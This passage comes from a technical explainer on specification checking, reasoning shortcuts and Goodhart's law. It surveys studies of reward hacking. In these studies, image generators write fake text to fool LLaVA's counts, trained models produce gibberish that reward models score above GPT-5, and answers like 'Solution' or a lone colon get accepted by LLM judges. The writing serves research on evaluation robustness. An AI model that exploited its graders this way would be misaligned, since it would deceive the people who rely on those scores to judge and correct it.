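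For example, suppose a network has two concept outputs, "red" and "octagonal", and sees three kinds of traffic sign: stop signs (red octagons), no-entry signs (red circles) and blue circles. Nobody labels the concepts. The only training signal is the rule that a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is red and octagonal.

For stop signs, both outputs must be "yes". For each of the other two kinds, the rule forbids only that both outputs be "yes", which leaves three possibilities. So $3 \times 3 = 9$ assignments of the concepts give perfect answers. One is the intended assignment. In another, "red" means octagonal and "octagonal" means red. In a third, "red" is "yes" for everything and "octagonal" is "yes" only for stop signs.

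Now add a second rule: a sign is a no-entry sign exactly when it is red and not octagonal. This fixes both outputs for no-entry signs, and it means that blue circles can't be "red". But two assignments remain:

| Sign | "Red" | "Octagonal", as intended | "Octagonal", as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | yes | yes | yes |
| No-entry sign | yes | no | no |
| Blue circle | no | no | yes |

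In the last column, "octagonal" means "octagonal or blue". The network satisfies both rules on every image and classifies every stop sign and no-entry sign correctly. The mistake would matter if someone reused the concept in a new rule, such as one about blue signs. A third rule, which identifies blue circles as the signs that are neither red nor octagonal, would remove this shortcut.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its main example, a network has to learn four digit concepts from constraints on their sums, and swapping the concepts for 1 and 2 leaves every constraint satisfied. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso (2023) formally link shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with the wrong concepts, so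 longer training doesn't necessarily help.

Even when the rules leave only one assignment, they don't determine which image features the network uses to produce it. If every sign in the training images has a rectangle whose colour depends on the type of sign, the network can learn "octagonal" as "has a rectangle in the stop-sign colour". The value of "octagonal" would be correct for every training image, and all three rules would hold. On a stop sign without a rectangle, the network could miss both "octagonal" and "stop sign" without violating the rules.

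Engineers can reduce the ambiguity by labelling some of the concepts directly, but Marconato and Teso argue that this has limits too. In the rectangle example, labels on the same pictures would not help, because the rectangle predicts the correct label for "octagonal" as well as the shape does. The labelled pictures have to separate the concept from the features that usually accompany it, as the blue, diamond-shaped stop sign does. A computer can generate thousands of such pictures for colours and shapes, but for a concept like "pedestrian about to cross", somebody would first have to think of the cues that might stand in for it.

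## What happens when a system is selected or trained to pass the oracle

In most of the cases so far, someone trained $f$ and then consulted the oracle. But developers who see a network fail a check usually change the network or the check and try again. Each round favours networks that pass, and a network can pass because it complies or because the oracle is wrong about it. Oracle errors that are rare at first can therefore become common among the networks that pass.

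Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants, all of which can occur in specification checking.

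Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure is a noisy version of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Similarly, if a developer compares fifty networks and picks the one with the highest rule-compliance score, part of that score probably comes from oracle errors that happened to favour that network.

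In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they were designed for. Mangal and colleagues tested their concept strengths on photographs, where wheels scored higher than ears by ordinary margins. A classifier with a far larger margin might get it from embeddings that no photograph produced in those tests.

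Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing the quality it indicates. Networks that recognise traffic signs well tend to produce outputs that satisfy the rules about those signs, so compliance is some evidence of good recognition. But compliance also rises if the concept detectors stop working, as it did for the VGG-16 network whose symbol detectors broke during retraining.

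Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Suppose a certification body publishes a reference stop-sign detector, and a manufacturer wants the certificate more than it wants safe braking. The manufacturer can train its cars to brake exactly when the detector outputs "yes", so that they ignore the signs the detector misses. The second party could in principle be the trained system itself, although *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the language models in its experiments as too weak for that.

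### Where the pressure comes from

Checking a finished network once doesn't select or train it to pass. Xie and colleagues trained their networks without using the properties and then ran the solver. The solver searches hard for inputs that violate the properties, but it doesn't change $f$. Unless the two networks rely on the same cue or share some other weakness, there is no particular reason to expect $f$ to fail where $g$ is wrong.

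Pressure can enter through the specification even if nobody touches the network. Suppose a faulty classifier has a 10% chance of passing a check with any one wording of the concepts. If engineers try twenty wordings and keep one that works, the classifier passes with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%,$$

assuming that the wordings succeed or fail independently. Real wordings overlap in meaning, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be above 10%. The same goes for trying different thresholds.

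Adjusting the scope is even more effective. Concept strengths change continuously, so if "wheels > ears" holds with some margin at one embedding, it also holds throughout a small enough box around it. A classifier therefore needs to satisfy the rule on only one truck photograph for a proof to succeed on some box. Mangal and colleagues reported their failed proofs along with the three that succeeded on very small boxes. A paper that reported only those three would have made the network look much better without stating anything false.

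Mangal and colleagues also kept only the predicates that already held on more than 95% of the training images. This makes sense if the other predicates failed because of bad concept directions. But the filter also removes predicates that failed because the network was wrong, and you can't tell from the percentage alone which was the cause.

Some of this adjustment is good engineering. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers update specifications along with the model, its training data and the evidence from its use, and use counterexamples from testing to help refine them. Their co-author Neider helped invent specification networks. They want engineers to treat large pretrained models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". However, each revision is another chance to keep a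 version that passes because of an oracle error, so the number of versions the engineers tried matters.

Developers also save many versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and may release one that passes. Hu and colleagues suggest using the predicates behind a failure to generate new inputs for repairing and retraining the model. The most direct way to push a network toward passing is to put the property itself into the training objective.

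### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate networks, of which 10 truly comply with the intended property. All 10 pass the check, and so do 5% of the other 990. The share of compliant networks among those that pass is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.05 \times 990} \approx 17\%.$$

Now suppose that developers train the candidates to pass, and that half of the non-compliant ones learn to do so without becoming compliant. The share falls to

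$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.5 \times 990} \approx 2\%.$$

An error rate measured before a system is trained to pass the oracle is little help in judging how much to trust a pass afterwards, even though the oracle is the same.

This example is pessimistic, because training on a property would normally also make some networks truly compliant. To keep the share of passing networks that comply at 17%, training would have to raise the number of compliant networks from 10 to about 92. The drop would also be proportionally smaller if more networks complied to begin with. If 500 of the 1,000 did, the share would fall from 95% to 67%.

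When the check gives a score instead of a pass or fail, Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model applies. The score $S$ is the true value $V$ plus an independent, normally distributed error $X$. If $V$ is also normal and both have mean zero, the expected value of a network with score $s$ is

$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of value and error. If the variances are equal, this is $s/2$, so half of any gain from selection is error. For example, with both standard deviations equal to 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is value and 2.3 is error. Someone who could select on value directly would get 3.2.

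A value of 2.3 is still far better than the average candidate's value of 0. Developers who know the variances can halve the score. *Embedded Agency* says this variant seems the easiest to beat, for much the same reason.

The result depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, one for which $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is raised. If the error is independent of the value and has a light enough tail, and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining candidates grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the value's, their average value falls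 back to that of an unselected candidate, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

A candidate can get a very high score because it is exceptionally valuable or because the oracle greatly overestimates it. When such overestimates are more common than exceptionally valuable candidates, the oracle has overestimated nearly all of the top scorers, and a very high score is no longer evidence of value.

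In this made-up example, 10,000 networks have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each network's score equals its true value, except that ten networks exploit an oracle error that adds 10 points to their scores.

| Pass mark | Networks that pass | Their average value | Average value if nobody had the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,595 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 237 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 23 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
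| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The error here can't exceed 10, so its tail isn't strictly heavy, but over this range it has the same effect as a heavy tail. Moderate selection works well, since ten bad networks out of 237 hardly matter. A stricter pass mark leaves almost only networks that exploit the error, even though it seems like the more careful choice.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which too much optimisation of a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

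CLIP's output cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a yes-or-no verdict has only two values. Kwa and colleagues mention bounded scores as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded score can still give compliant and exploiting networks the same top score, in which case the calculation with 17% and 2% applies again. The optimistic half of their result also requires error and value to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably not true in practice.

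### What the trained system controls

How easily training can exploit an oracle depends on how much of the oracle's input the trained system can change. The system may control only its own output, or the embedding that the oracle reads, or the whole image.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, show how to train a network on a logical property. They choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average over the training data of

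$$\lambda\, L(x, y; f_\theta) + (1-\lambda) \max_{x' \in P} \ell_Q\big(f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on a training example $(x, y)$. In the second, $P$ is the set of inputs the property applies to, and $\ell_Q$ measures how badly the output breaks the "then" part. The maximum is the worst violation in $P$, as in adversarial training, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

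Flinkow and colleagues apply the method to handwritten digits and to a controller for a glider drone. They argue that it suits controllers particularly well, because sensor readings such as speed and distance have an exact physical meaning. Such a property contains no oracle, so a network that satisfies it does what the engineers wrote down.

The framework requires $P$ to consist of ranges of input values, so "if $g$ detects a stop sign" can't be the "if" part. One could get around this by freezing $g$ and moving it to the "then" part, which becomes "$g$ outputs 'no' or $f$ brakes". The search for violations then returns images on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ keeps driving, including red balloons and faint patterns on empty roads. Since $f$ controls only its own output, it learns to brake at all of them. The search never returns a stop sign that $g$ misses.

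The likely result is that $f$ copies $g$, mistakes included. If the rest of the training punishes unnecessary braking and has few examples of the signs that $g$ misses, $f$ may end up failing at all of them. But it can't make $g$ miss more signs, because nothing it outputs affects the current image. (A car's steering does affect what its camera sees next, so this separation isn't perfect for a moving vehicle.)

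In the CLIP construction the concept strengths come from $f$'s own embedding, so training can change them as well as the predicted label. Flinkow and colleagues' software can convert a rule into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one of the logics it offers, "$A$ or $B$" has the value $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of $A$ and $B$. The rule "predict truck implies wheels > ears" means "not truck, or wheels > ears". Suppose $f$ mistakes a dog for a truck, with values of 0.1 for "not truck" and 0.3 for "wheels > ears". The rule then has the value 0.37. A small increase in "not truck" raises this by 0.7 times the increase, and a small increase in "wheels > ears" raises it by 0.9 times. Training on the rule therefore gives slightly more weight to changing the dog's concept strengths than to changing its wrong label. The usual penalty for wrong labels favors correcting the label,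 but it applies only if the dog is in the training data.

Changing the concept strengths can be very cheap. Write $q$ for the difference between the scaled concept directions for wheels and ears, so that "wheels > ears" holds exactly when $(Mw + d) \cdot q > 0$. Let $u = M^{\top} q$ and suppose the encoder adds $t\,u$ to every embedding, for some positive number $t$. The left-hand side then rises by

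$$t\, (Mu) \cdot q = t\, \|u\|^2.$$

If the shift $t$ is large enough, the wheel score exceeds the ear score in every photograph in the dataset, including those of dogs. The head can subtract a constant from its scores to cancel the shift, so every image keeps its old label. The network now satisfies the rule on every photograph without having learned anything about wheels.

Engineers could undo this trick by refitting the map from $f$'s embeddings to CLIP's, because the new $d$ would absorb the shift. The trick would also break rules such as "predict cat implies ears > wheels". However, training could produce a shift that depends on the class $f$ is about to output, towards wheels for trucks and towards ears for cats. Refitting the map would probably leave most of this shift in place, since trucks do have wheels and the shift agrees with CLIP on nearly every correctly classified image. If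 $f$ mistook a dog for a truck, the dog's embedding would also shift towards wheels.

This resembles the reasoning shortcuts that arise when rules are the only training signal for a concept. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that deciding whether a set of rules permits such shortcuts is coNP-complete, even when the intended meaning of each concept is given, so no known method is fast in all cases. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes the shortcuts is also computationally hard.

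A system that produces the image itself has the most freedom, because it can add any pattern, background or written word that raises the oracle's score. Text-to-image generators are such systems, and researchers have now trained them against vision-language models in many experiments.

### Image generators that learn what the scorer rewards

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely. They asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, what was happening in each image. The reward was the similarity between LLaVA's description and the original prompt, as measured by a second program. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".

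The images became much more faithful to the prompts, including some that the original generator had never managed. They also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that this may be because animals doing human activities are more often drawn than photographed, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

When the prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write text loosely resembling that number into the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA then reported the requested number. This is a typographic attack that nobody designed. The generator learned it from the score alone, without access to LLaVA's weights. Black and colleagues don't report how often this happened. For their other results, they inspected the checkpoints and chose the last one before the images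 began to deteriorate, so those results also depended on human judgement.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using only the score from CLIP, which is a different model from LLaVA. They also tracked three learned scorers not used in training. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which images people prefer. The table shows how the scores changed from those of the original generator.

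| Scorer | After 100 steps | After 200 | After 300 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, CLIP's score rose with almost no loss in HP. In the last 100 steps, it gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. ICT rose too, so the images probably did fit their prompts better and the gain in CLIP's score wasn't just error. CLIP was also the weakest of the four at predicting which of two images people prefer, with 60.3% accuracy compared with 72.9% for HPS and about 88% for the other two.

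Ba and colleagues think part of the problem is that all prompts share one target score. For some prompts, no good image can reach the target, so training continues until it produces a bad one that scores higher. A specification with one threshold for every kind of picture could have the same effect on a system trained to meet it.

Researchers call such results *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured reward while failing to achieve, or even harming, what the reward was meant to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. They include HPS, a version of CLIP retrained on human preferences, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the image. Grounding DINO is the closest of these scorers to a stop-sign detector. The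 paper also tests a language model trained to judge whether image and prompt match, and a combination of HPS with the object detector.

Training on HPS produced garish colours, and training on the detector produced plain scenes with centred objects. With all four rewards, the images contained structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with one clean image and one containing such errors in each pair. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46 and scored the faulty one higher in 13.

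The detector seldom scores a warped racket higher than a good one. It usually gives both the same score, and training does not discourage errors that don't lower the score. A stop-sign detector that accepts warped signs would do little harm in a camera, because warped signs are rare on the road, but it would do more harm if it were used to judge a program that generates road scenes for testing.

In this study, training on HPS alone produced real improvements as well as errors. On a separate benchmark, the resulting generator scored higher than the original for consistency with the prompt (0.296 compared with 0.242) and even for realism (0.452 compared with 0.355).

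*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two simpler checks. GenEval tests whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and another program tests whether the text in an image is legible and correct. The researchers trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one check at a time, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

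| Generator | GenEval | Text accuracy | CLIP score | HPSv3 (predicted preference) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.58 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Trained on text accuracy | 0.52 | 0.93 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |

The generator trained on GenEval nearly always passed, but its images were noisy with blurred backgrounds, and the predicted preference fell by almost a third. Its CLIP score went up slightly, so checking the images with CLIP as well would not have revealed the problem.

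He and colleagues also tested counting, the task that had produced the misspelled turtles. They trained on images of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original generator got the number right 1% of the time, and the one trained without a penalty got it right 28% of the time. Training against an automatic counter therefore taught the generator something about numbers that applied beyond the training range. A checker that examines the objects is probably harder to satisfy by putting writing in the image than one that describes the picture.

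HPSv3 has its own weaknesses as a reward. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 was asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person to the picture and still got a high score, probably because HPSv3 favours attractive pictures of people. *AR-GRPO* (2025) tried to limit hacking by rounding the scores from CLIP and HPSv2 to three levels, so that small increases often add no reward. The CLIP reward stayed fairly flat, so the experiment shows little about what stronger pressure on CLIP would have done.

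### A simulated robot that learned to kneel

The results with robots are more encouraging. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid using only CLIP and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each step the simulator rendered an image of the robot, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the sentence's. Mangal and colleagues use the same quantity as the strength of a concept.

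For each of eight tasks, the researchers took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of them then watched 100 attempts and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half of the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The videos are public, so readers can check these judgments.

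Selecting by CLIP's score gave the intended behaviour on five tasks. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to CLIP's limited ability to distinguish small differences in posture, and suspect that the robot's round feet make it very hard or impossible to stand on one leg. They describe CLIP rewards as remarkably robust if the model is large enough, but leave robustness against optimisation pressure to future work.

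The robot had far less freedom than an image generator. It could move its body, but the researchers chose the camera, the colours and the background, and it could not add the word "kneeling" to the scene. This is probably one reason nothing like the turtles appeared. The setting still affected the success rate at kneeling, which was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%.

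Rocamonde and colleagues also trained the robot to kneel with four sizes of CLIP. It succeeded every time with the largest and never with the other three. They had measured beforehand how closely each model's scores matched human labels of kneeling and not kneeling, using the distance

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{1 - \rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between CLIP's score and the human label over a collection of robot poses. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, and nothing in it pointed to a jump from 0% to 100% between the two largest. The statistical tests of *rep* in the RIVAL10 study are also averages over a fixed set of images. They may be just as poor at predicting whether an oracle will hold up when someone trains against it.

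### No classifier has yet been caught

No one appears to have published a study showing that a classifier trained to satisfy a verification oracle learned to exploit the oracle's errors. Xie and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues checked fixed networks. Dankworth and colleagues retrained classifiers on images from attacks on the rules, but didn't set out to test whether the networks would learn to exploit the concept detectors' errors. The clear cases of exploitation come from image generators, which control the scorer's entire input.

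Those results don't carry over directly to classifiers. A classifier can't draw letters on a photograph, and the penalty for wrong labels favors informative embeddings. But the shift along $u$ requires no drawing and doesn't reduce accuracy, and gradient descent is good at finding such changes.

The experiment would take little compute by current standards. One could train ResNet18 on RIVAL10 with the truck rules in the objective, then check the rules on new photographs using three sources: concept strengths from ResNet18's own embedding, concept strengths from CLIP's image encoder, and attributes that people marked by hand. If compliance rose a lot in the first check and hardly at all in the other two, the network would have learned to satisfy the oracle without satisfying the rules. Misclassified images would be the most informative, since the rules are supposed to expose them, but ResNet18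 makes so few errors on the test images that the experiment would need more photographs or a weaker classifier.

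## The parallel with reward hacking against learned reward models

No one seems to have observed a classifier exploiting a verification oracle, but researchers have studied a similar problem for years in chatbots trained against reward models. How well their findings apply to specifications depends on how similar the two situations are.

### From preference pairs to a trained chatbot

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts $x$, have a language model write two answers $y_0$ and $y_1$ to each, and ask people which is better. The reward model $R$ is usually a language model too, with a final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

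$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big)}.$$

If $y_0$ scores 2 points higher than $y_1$, this probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the weights of $R$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i^{+} \succ y_i^{-} \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_i^{-}$ the one they rejected. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a single score means little, as with CLIP's cosines.

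Developers then use the reward model to improve the chatbot. The simplest method, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's weights. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual quantity to maximise:

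$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot, or *policy*, gives the answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this training. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than before, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$.

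### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

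If $J_1$ is the measured reward and $J_2$ the true one, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the measured reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a measured reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both. The two rewards are hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

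Suppose the measured reward counts the bedroom as well. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the rewards are now unhackable, because the uncounted kitchen can't outweigh a counted room. But if the robot may act at random, the rewards are still hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic has a measured and true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, has a measured reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9, so the worse robot again gets the higher measured reward.

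Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Two reward functions can be unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't rank policies identically, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and that change is possible because a stochastic policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely. On a finite set of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable rewards always exist.

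A learned reward model will almost never rank all policies exactly as people would, so it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest treating learned rewards as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized", and checking the resulting policy before using it.

A reward counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair among infinitely many policies, and training may never come near that pair, so the theorem is less worrying in practice than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and they mention a study that deliberately used flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from an ordinary policy, such as typical human driving, under which the measured and true rewards are correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising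 the measured reward gives a lower true reward than the ordinary policy does.

### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far optimisation could go before it did harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

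The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$ and the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond that point, the optimised model is worse than the original.

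The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10.

The gold score fell less when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their experiment could not measure any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

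Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

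$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The intuition is that $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of $\log M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, multiplies this square root by only about 1.4. The formula also suggests that developers should increase how far they let the policy move only as the logarithm of the amount of data. The fit was excellent, although plain $\log M$ fitted the data almost as well.

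Developers can also collect new preferences as the chatbot changes. In each round, people compare answers from the latest policy, and the developers retrain the reward model on their choices and optimise the policy against it again. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score became negative at divergences above about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences.

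The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The best results came from training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original weights each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training from the latest weights, the policy did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

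### Gibberish with excellent scores

All of these experiments measure gradual decline. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for much more extreme errors. They trained a language model to attack a reward model, but scrambled the language model's output before the reward model scored it. A language model writes in tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words. The researchers either used a fixed random shuffle to replace almost every token with another, or decoded the token numbers with a different model's vocabulary. Both methods turned sensible sentences into nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to raise the score of the scrambled text, using nothing from the reward model except its scores.

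Zhang and colleagues attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The researchers generated eight answers to each of 100 prompts and compared each answer's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama version: average score | Share that beat GPT-5 | Qwen version: average score | Share that beat GPT-5 |
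|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled tokens | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack on the Llama version produced repeated programming terms, such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", and fragments of several languages. This output scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

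Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply favour unfamiliar text. The shuffled output also scored badly before training, averaging −18.15 on the Llama version. The errors are rare, and finding them took a search. They can also be missed in shorter samples. The answers from the other-vocabulary attack had an average score above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792.

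The researchers left out the KL penalty, and their scrambling prevented the attacking model from submitting readable text, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary training would turn a chatbot's answers into gibberish.

### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different failure by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model to answer questions, using another language model as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers agreed. During one run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them.

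Zhao and colleagues then tested judges from several companies with ten such answers, including a single colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of judging.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
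| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of the results in the other columns. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one, but accepted empty answers about five times as often. Letting the judge reason before deciding and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. On grade-school mathematics, doing so raised the smaller Qwen model's acceptance rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

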